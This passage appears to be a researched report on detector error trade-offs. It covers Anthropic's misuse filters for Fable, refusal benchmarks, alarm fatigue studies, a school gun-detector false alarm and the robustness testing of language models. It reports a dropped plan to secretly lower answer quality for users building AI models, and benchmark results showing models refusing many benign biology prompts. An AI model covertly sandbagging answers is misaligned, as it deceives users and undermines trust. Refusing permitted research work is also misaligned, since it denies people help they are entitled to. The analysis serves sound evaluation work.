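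The filter may have been following its rules on the protein question, even though the result looks like an error. Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked. Helping the person who asked about protein would require changing such rules, not retraining a filter to follow them more accurately.

#### The hidden restriction

The strongest criticism concerned a restriction that would have been invisible to users. In Fable's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

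The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared it would obstruct academic research and make it hard to trust any of the company's models. Late on the day after the release, Anthropic dropped the plan and said it would openly switch such users to Opus 4.8 instead.

A hidden response prevents people trying to evade the filter from knowing when it has caught them. But it makes each false alarm more harmful, because a legitimate user may rely on a bad answer without realizing it. It also stops users from reporting false alarms, and the company needs those reports to improve the filter.

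#### Later adjustments

The US government ordered restrictions on Fable days after its launch, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic suspended access and later restored it.

In August, Anthropic released a new biology filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the filter on new examples. Users could now get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. If the new filter flags nothing that the old one allowed, it would still block at most about 15% of the requests that led to the earlier fallbacks.

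Anthropic says the new filter is better at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones and still generally triggers on harmful content. It doesn't give miss rates for the two versions, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the improvement came from better discriminability and how much from a more lenient boundary, which might also let more dangerous requests through.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. These subjects are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The wording of a request may not show the user's purpose, so no filter that reads only the text can reliably separate medical requests from weapons requests.

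Information about the user can help determine how strict a filter should be. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to models with more permissive biology filters. If dangerous intent is 100 times rarer among verified researchers than among other users, evidence from the text has to be about 100 times stronger to justify blocking a verified researcher.

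By September, some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. On its help page, Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false alarms on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

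At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that were not strong enough. This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the company's next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the setbacks have led to "costly delays".

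Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In June, Anthropic accepted many false alarms to release a model sooner, but in November it accepted a delay instead. The delay was reasonable if no threshold on the existing filters would have kept both false alarms and missed misuse at tolerable levels, though Anthropic's critics may reply that outsiders have no figures to check this.

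### Why a refusal rate alone misranks models

Testers often check for over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the first benchmark designed for this purpose, includes 250 safe prompts in ten categories. Safe prompts reveal only over-refusal, so testers also need prompts that a model should refuse.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared responses to requests at different levels of risk in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing or analysing proteins. The prompts in each set differ only in the protein. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version one from an especially dangerous pathogen or a toxin. In May 2026 they ran each prompt five times on 19 models, all older than Fable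 5.

Youden's J measures how well a model distinguishes the risk levels. It is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives refusals on a separate control, explained below.

| Model | All prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J | Should-refuse control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
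| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.06 | 89% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1% |

The overall refusal rate counts both correct refusals and false alarms, so it rises whenever either does. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall rate, which would make it look like the safest model, but it refused benign and dual-use prompts almost equally often. Grok 4.20 refused half as many prompts and was the best at distinguishing between the two types.

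Like the balanced sepsis thresholds, J ignores base rates and how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so it isn't a full measure of quality either. Grok has a higher J than Opus 4.6, but it answered 18% of the dual-use prompts, all of which Opus refused. If one biology request in 1,000 were dual-use, Opus 4.6 would be the better choice for anyone who considers a miss at least 1,650 times as bad as a false alarm, which isn't an extreme view when a miss could contribute to a biological weapon.

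Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a regression, not a safety improvement. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign, so the change clearly makes the system less useful to researchers. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show a safety improvement. Stricter filters might have caught disguised requests, but the benchmark doesn't include any. The test also covered Anthropic's whole service, including any separate filters, so the results don't show how the model would behave on its own.

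#### The should-refuse control

Counting every answer to a dual-use prompt as a miss is also questionable, because those prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might lead to an antidote. A low refusal rate could therefore mean the model fails to detect danger, or that its developer has decided to permit such work.

The should-refuse control helps tell these apart. It consists of 15 prompts that ask for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-designed model to refuse at least 95% of them. Nemotron and Mistral Large 3 both answered almost all of the main prompts, but Nemotron refused 89% of the control prompts and Mistral refused 1%. Calculating J with the control prompts instead of the dual-use prompts moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth place to second.

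Fifteen prompts are enough to identify a model that refuses almost nothing, but not to establish that a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Repeating each prompt five times adds little information about other prompts. A model that refused all 15 might still answer up to about 18% of similar requests. The prompts are also blunt, so refusing them doesn't show that a model would recognise a less obvious danger.

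A count of refusals also leaves out answers that hedge but still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few dual-use prompts, but it fully complied with only 16% of them and gave partial help with 64%. Some of those partial answers may have omitted the dangerous part, while others may have included it with a warning. Someone has to read the answers to tell which ones were misses.

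## How people respond to too many or too few alarms

A misuse filter can block a request by itself, but a sepsis alert or a gun detector only notifies people, and the outcome depends on how they respond. The hit rate of a detector and its users together can therefore be very different from that of the detector alone.

One reason is that people have time to check only so many alarms. Suppose that each day 20 real events happen and reviewers can check 100 alarms. At a strict threshold, the detector raises 90 alarms a day, 12 of them for real events. At a lenient threshold, it raises 400, 18 of them for real events.

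| Threshold | Alarms | Detector's hit rate | Events found if reviewers check in no particular order | Events found if they check the highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| Lenient | 400 | 90% | 4.5 on average | 12 or slightly more |

When reviewers have more alarms than they can check and check them in no particular order, the number of events they find is, on average, the number of checks times the precision. The lenient threshold has a precision of 4.5%, so 100 checks find an average of 4.5 events, however high the detector's hit rate is.

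Ranking the alarms by score solves this, because the 90 highest-scoring alarms at the lenient threshold are the same 90 that the strict threshold raises. But reviewers can rank a whole day's alarms only after the day ends, which is too late for sepsis. If they answer alarms as they arrive, they run out of checks about a quarter of the way through the day, and someone who wanted to hide an event could use up the checks on purpose.

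### Compliance and reliance

The example assumes that reviewers judge the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. In alarm fatigue, people who receive many alarms come to answer more slowly, check less carefully or stop answering. The cry-wolf effect is the part of this decline caused by learning that the alarms are often false.

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work while it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on precision, and reliance only on how often silence is correct.

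Both affect how many events people catch. If H is the detector's hit rate, c the chance that people act on a true alarm, and u the chance that they notice an event the detector missed, then

joint hit rate = H·c + (1 − H)·u.

False alarms tend to lower c. Trusting that the detector's silence means all is well tends to lower u, because people stop looking for problems themselves.

### False-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids

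In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) measured both responses in 32 students who had to do two tasks at once. The students had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. The value left that range in half of the 80 scored trials.

One group had no aid, and three groups each had an aid that gave spoken alerts. One aid made no errors. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

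| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Failures the students caught | Students' d′ | Time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 96% | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 56% | 100% | 93% | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Miss-prone | 100% | 56% | 96% | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The share of failures caught follows from how often the students agreed with each aid. The miss-prone aid flagged only 20% of failures, but the students acted on every true alarm and noticed 95% of the failures it missed, so the joint hit rate was 96%. The false-alarm-prone aid flagged every failure, and the joint hit rate was 93%. Students with that aid also reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% for the miss-prone aid and 7% for the perfect one.

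An aid that never missed a failure left people slower and less accurate than having no aid. Its alarms were correct 56% of the time, much more often than the sepsis alerts. The students responded to 93% of its true alarms, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first.

False alarms also reduced reliance. This aid was never wrong when it was silent, so the students could have ignored the gauge until it spoke. But even before any alert or failure, their average error on the joystick task was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid. The averages for the other two groups were 98 and 131. (The published text gives the lower figure to the unaided group while describing the perfect aid as an improvement, so it has probably swapped them.)

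Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may come to see the aid as generally unreliable without distinguishing between its errors. They also say the students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert. That might have been sensible, since an alert came in 72 of the 80 trials and nearly half of the alerts were false.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their data support this well for the gauge task, but on the joystick task the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant, with only seven or eight students in each group. In an earlier experiment with simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and also found that frequent false alarms drew attention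 away from other tasks. Later results are more mixed. In one comparison, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, though each affected both. In a mine-detection task, the false-alarm rate had no effect on people's trust in the aid.

The result for misses probably doesn't carry over to most real monitors. The students had the gauge in front of them, half of the trials contained a failure, and the needle stayed out of range until they noticed. Nobody watches thousands of school cameras that way, so u is close to zero there and most of what the detector misses goes unnoticed.

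### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

People can also fail to use good information when alarms aren't especially frequent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave more than 225 professional radiologists an AI model's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, Alex Moehring told Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. Copying its predictions would have improved most of their assessments. Yet on average, seeing the predictions did not make them more accurate.

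Their assessments moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when its predictions were confident, especially when it predicted that a patient did not have a condition, but uncertain predictions left them less accurate than they had been without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

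The second error, called correlation neglect, means counting the same evidence twice. If a shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, seeing the shadow should raise a patient's probability of pneumonia from 10% to 31%, as in the earlier blood test example. If the AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, its report adds no information, and the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%.

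Giving the AI too little weight partly cancels this mistake. With a weight of one half, the probability in the example is 47%, still too high but closer. Training people to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate if they go on double-counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the same result from a mathematical model. In that model, a weak AI makes people who double-count less accurate and a moderately good one helps them, but when the AI is very good, the human mostly adds noise. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the underlying point that extra information can harm people only if they combine it incorrectly, as they do when they overlook the overlap.

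A better detector therefore does not guarantee better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Radiologists could still contribute, since they improved when they received patient information that the AI lacked.

People seem to underweight AI advice for different reasons. In a separate study that Moehring describes, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. They underweighted the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own readings about right but undervalued the AI. *Learning from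 an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people also stuck too closely to their own first assessments.

Other radiologists have relied too much on AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

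These findings can both be true. Anyone who gives a usually reliable AI some weight will sometimes accept its errors, and can still give it too little weight overall. The form of the advice may also matter, since Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite rating they could adopt unchanged, while the others saw predictions with varying confidence.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's detector, which scans video from school cameras for guns, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Trained staff cancelled the alert, but police officers still pointed guns at Allen, then handcuffed and searched him.

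Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

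The detector flagged a harmless object as a possible gun. The state's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to findings quoted in The Banner. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Omnilert's staff also reviewed the image and passed it on because the object closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

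Errors like this were routine. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Allen and three other students describe the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Most presumably were, but some may have been correct detections, such as an officer's own pistol.

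A precision below 1% can still be reasonable if the only immediate response is for a trained person to look at a picture. In the students' case, the review worked as intended and identified the mistake within about two minutes. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person less than half an hour.

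The response went wrong afterwards. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, but most had no part in reviewing it. The principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could lead someone to overlook the separate text message announcing the cancellation. The principal, by their own account to investigators, noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit alleges instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, and no court has ruled on it.

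This was excessive compliance, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, because someone acted on a kind of alarm that was almost always false. Sending each alert to many people makes that more likely. If each of 15 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, and they acted independently, about 1.5% of cancelled alerts would still lead to a needless police response.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because the school system supplied no attendance records. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, a weakness reported in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate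 based on color*.

The inspector general also found no racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this finding. According to The Banner, the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race, but a detector that isn't given race can still produce more false alarms for one group than another. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather also doubts that the principal would have reported white students, which is a concern about the response rather than the software.

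The same company's system missed a gun in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the detector was active but the gun was never visible to its cameras. A lower threshold would have made no difference. The lack of an alarm meant only that the cameras had not captured a gun, which gave people in the school little reason to feel safe.

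### Designing the alert

**Graded alerts** give people a reason to treat some alarms differently from others. In the example at the start, the detector could mark the 90 highest-scoring alarms as urgent and the other 310 as low priority. Reviewers could then check the urgent ones as they arrived instead of waiting until the end of the day to rank them. About 13% of the urgent alarms would be real, compared with 2% of the rest. With 100 checks a day, reviewers would have time for only 10 low-priority alarms and would find almost nothing in them, so these alarms are worth sending only if someone has a quicker way to deal with them. Sending them might also do harm, since Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms can weaken trust in the whole system.

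An alert's confidence rating has to mean what it appears to mean. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A principal could easily read that as a 90% chance of a gun, though fewer than 1% of all alerts needed the police.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared **attention signals and action signals** in full games of chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries. At critical moments, an action signal showed the best move, while an attention signal showed only that the moment was important. Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals improved both the immediate move and later ones. For expert players, an attention signal gave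 over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while weaker players needed more explicit help.

This favours attention signals for skilled people who have time to think, such as a doctor reviewing a patient over several hours. Poulidis and colleagues accept that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction. Their chess signals were also highly accurate and came only at moments that mattered, so the experiment didn't test how well people respond to attention signals that are usually false.

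**Coarser information** can help people who give an AI's score the wrong weight. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve the loans they expected borrowers to repay. Specialists who saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no score. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

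Giving people less information can improve their decisions because one message then covers both weak and strong cases. Suppose the AI puts the chance of repayment at 55%. A specialist who undervalues the AI and has slight doubts about the applicant may refuse the loan. If the message is only "above 50%", the score could also be 90%, so the specialist is more likely to approve. Thresholds of 30% and 70% worked less well than 50%. In theory, the best threshold is close to the one the cost rule gives, which is the score at which someone relying only on the AI would change their decision.

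The loan experiment suited this method unusually well because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so any message that made them follow the AI more closely was likely to help. A radiologist who knows the patient's history, however, may need to see whether the AI's estimate is 51% or 99% to decide how far that history should change the conclusion. Moehring also suggests training the AI to concentrate on information that the human isn't already using, which would reduce the overlap that causes double-counting.

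**Human checks before serious responses** work like the second stage of a misuse filter. The first stage can raise many false alarms with little harm, but only if nobody can act on an alarm until it has passed the second. At Kenwood, the principal could reach the police without going through the safety office, so the office's cancellation of the alert didn't stop the police. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". One way to ensure this is to send unreviewed alerts only to the reviewers, and to have a cancellation replace the original image on every recipient's screen instead of arriving as a separate message. A police dispatcher could also confirm an alert's current status before sending officers.

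Reviewers who cancel more than 99 of every 100 alerts may begin to cancel them without looking closely. The cry-wolf effect would do the most harm at this stage. Review also takes time. The student in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even a two-minute review would be too slow to stop an attack like that. A school could let an unreviewed alert trigger something quick and fairly harmless, such as locking the outer doors, while armed officers wait for the reviewer's decision.

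## Testing for both failures, before and after release

Reviewers see only the alarms that a system raises, so its developers have to look for missed signals deliberately. Before release, a tester can make two edited versions of an ordinary case, one with a change that shouldn't affect the output and one with a change that should affect it in a stated way. Both kinds of change can come from a specification such as the earlier table for vital signs, where renaming the columns should not affect the estimated risk but a fall in oxygen should raise it.

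The tester then reports two scores. The false-change rate is the share of harmless edits that altered the output, and the response rate is the share of meaningful edits that altered it as required. With a single combined score, opposite failures can look the same. If each of 100 cases has one harmless edit and one meaningful edit, a model that never changes its output handles 100 of the 200 edits correctly, and so does a model that always changes it. Both score 50%, although the first needs to be more sensitive and the second less.

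### CheckList and contrast sets

Two papers from 2020 made this kind of test common for language models. In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its code. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the output in a particular direction. The last two need no labelled answers, like the clinical rules in the earlier specification.

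Ribeiro and colleagues tried them on commercial systems that rate text as positive or negative. The table shows how often three of these systems failed on tweets about airlines.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one place name for another; the rating should stay the same | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a sentence such as "You are lame"; the rating should not become more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

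Google's system did worst on both tests. But the second test counts a failure only when the rating rises by more than 0.1, so a system that ignored the insult would pass. Similarly, a system that ignored oxygen would pass the clinical rule that the risk must not fall when oxygen falls.

The paper's best example of paired testing uses two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but if the name is replaced in only one, the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both names and 35.1% of those that changed one. RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models had about 91% accuracy on the standard test, which did not reveal how often they overlooked whom a question was about.

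In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) focuses on small edits that usually change the correct label. Experts, preferably the people who built the data set, make these edits to examples from its test portion. The paper describes adversarial examples as almost the opposite, since their correct label stays the same. Experts write contrast sets without reference to any particular model, so the same set can be used to compare several.

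A good score on a contrast set is only an upper limit on how well the model handles small changes, since the experts can't think of every edit. The score can also be misleading if developers have trained the model on edits of the same type, so testers should keep some types of edit out of training.

Jae Joong Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, reports both scores for nine models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. Harmless edits reworded the caption, and meaningful ones changed an object, a colour or a number so that the caption no longer fitted. Four of the models show the range:

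| Model | Average change in score after rewording | Average drop after a contradictory edit | Original caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 54% |
| SigLIP base (384) | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46% |

The base version of SigLIP has both failures. Rewording changes its score more than a contradiction does, and the contradiction moves the score in the wrong direction. The large version is nearly as steady under rewording as OpenCLIP, so the two would look similar on an invariance test alone. But the large version scores the true caption higher only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

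SigLIP models are good at ordinary image classification, so it is odd that they can't distinguish a correct object from a wrong one. A fault in how the experiment ran them could also explain this, and someone should rule that out before attributing the failure to the models. The test's rewordings were also mostly easy, such as putting "a photo of" before the caption. More thorough paraphrases roughly doubled EVA02-CLIP's average change.

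### Why a template answer passes every invariance test

Many tests still check only harmless edits, especially where people disagree about the right answer. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 invented situations. The models saw each situation as written and again with irrelevant material added, such as an unrelated story, extra details or an old chat. The researchers converted the lists into embeddings to compare them.

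The irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in content, with an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. For comparison, each model's lists for pairs of unrelated situations had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69. The researchers conclude that the models mostly kept identifying the same features, which is a more hopeful result than some earlier studies reached.

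As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave the same template answer to everything would get a perfect score on this test, just as a constant model does best on a consistency penalty. If it always answered "honesty, fairness and avoiding harm", its lists with and without the irrelevant story would have a similarity of 1, the highest possible value. Adding more kinds of irrelevant material would not fix this.

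The comparison with unrelated situations does catch this extreme case. The template model would also have a similarity of 1 there, so the gap between the two figures would be zero. For the real models, the gap was at least 0.16 and mostly between 0.20 and 0.25, so they were not simply repeating a template. The gap is therefore more informative than the raw similarity.

This standard is still easy to exceed, because unrelated situations differ in almost everything. A model that recognised only the general subject, such as a loan between friends, could exceed it and still miss the detail that decides the case. A tester could change that one detail, so that the lender has allowed the borrower to delay repayment, and check whether the list changes accordingly. Embeddings can miss such small differences, so it would be better to look for the specific feature in the list.

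### Subtracting random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A tester who asks once, edits the request and asks again can't tell whether the edit made the difference. The tester first needs to repeat the unchanged request and measure how much the answers vary on their own, which is called the noise floor.

Suppose a model sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. The tester submits one message ten times and gets 8 "urgent" and 2 "routine", then submits a harmless rewording ten times and gets 5 of each. If the tester compares one answer to each version, the two answers differ in 50 of the 100 possible pairs (8 × 5 + 2 × 5), an apparent failure rate of 50%. Two answers to the unchanged message also differ in 16 of the 45 possible pairs, or 36%, so only about 14 percentage points of the apparent failure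 rate can be attributed to the rewording.

Even those 14 points could be luck. To check, the tester repeatedly splits all 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and counts how often the groups differ by at least three "urgent" answers, the difference between the real groups. This happens in 35% of all possible splits, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the rewording mattered. With 40 answers to each version and the same proportions, 32 and 20 "urgent", a difference at least that large would arise in only 0.9% of splits.

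Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to free text, where two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect k answers to the original request and k to the edited one.
2. Convert the answers into embeddings. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer with every edited one.
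3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The result, T, is the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers into two new groups many times, and calculate T again each time.

If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large effect. The method reuses the same answers for every shuffle, which saves money because calls to the model are the main expense. It shuffles answers rather than similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

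Rauba and colleagues used the method to produce the two scores of a paired test. They asked models for advice on patients' risk of heart disease, then edited the patients' details. Some edits, such as a new name, should not have affected the advice, while others, such as a higher cholesterol level, moved the patient into a different category under the British guidelines. If an edit counts as a detected change when p is below a chosen threshold, the first set of edits gives a false-alarm rate and the second gives a hit rate. Varying the threshold traces out an ROC curve. The best model depended on the false-alarm rate the user would accept. It was Phi-3 at a limit of 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

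A test with few answers rarely detects any change, so a model scores well on steadiness under harmless edits and poorly on responsiveness to meaningful ones. A tester who wants a model to pass an invariance test could therefore collect too little data. Reports should give the number of answers and the smallest effect that the test could reliably have found.

Testing many edits creates the opposite risk, false detections. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues told nine models to act as one of eight characters while answering a health question. The researchers expected answers to stay the same for four medical roles, such as a doctor, and to change for four others, such as a comedian. GPT-4 behaved roughly as expected, with detectable changes for none of the medical roles and two of the others. Gemma-2-9B did the reverse, changing for three medical roles and none of the others. However,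 72 comparisons at the 5% level should produce three or four detections by chance if no role had any effect, and the experiment produced only 18 in total. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests and collecting more answers to make up for the lost sensitivity. It is also debatable whether the medical content of an answer should change because a comedian is giving it.

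### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

The way researchers mark answers, like random variation, can make a model look over-sensitive. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that marking accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to phrasing. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 phrasings of the instructions. They first marked the answers with the usual fixed rules, which look for a particular format or compare the probabilities the model gives the listed options. Then they had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

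On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the phrasing. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under the fixed rules and half a point under the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also much more consistent under the judge, with an average correlation between phrasings of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both methods.

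Studies from 2026 still find prompt sensitivity. Qin and colleagues, who studied how combinations of words contribute to a model's score, give an example in which changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were generally more sensitive than models that use all of them. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that reordering the sentences in medical questions often caused errors, while substituting synonyms usually did little harm.

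| Study | Models | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Multiple choice and free text | Fixed rules, then a language-model judge |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models | Multiple choice | Probability of the correct token |
| Alkaeed | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older medical models | Medical multiple choice | Answer key, similarity and obedience to format |

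Neither 2026 study refutes Hua and colleagues. Qin and colleagues score the probability of one token, which is close to the practice that Hua and colleagues criticise, and they are mainly interested in what happens inside the model. Alkaeed's models are old, and two of them, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, predate chat models.

Hua and colleagues' own results provide the best evidence that some of the sensitivity is real. They had people mark the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, under all 12 phrasings. On 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same for every phrasing, which they take as support for their view. But on the other 27%, the phrasing changed whether the answer was marked right or wrong. On the hardest science benchmark, this happened on 48% of questions. The models always chose their most likely next word, so random word choice can't explain these changes. The 73%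 also includes questions that a model got wrong under every phrasing, so it may overstate how consistent the models are.

Both findings can be true because, as in Sadrieh's tests, an average hides many of the changes on single questions. Once the marking is sensible, phrasing mostly doesn't matter for ranking models, but a patient who asks one question may still get the wrong answer because of how they worded it.

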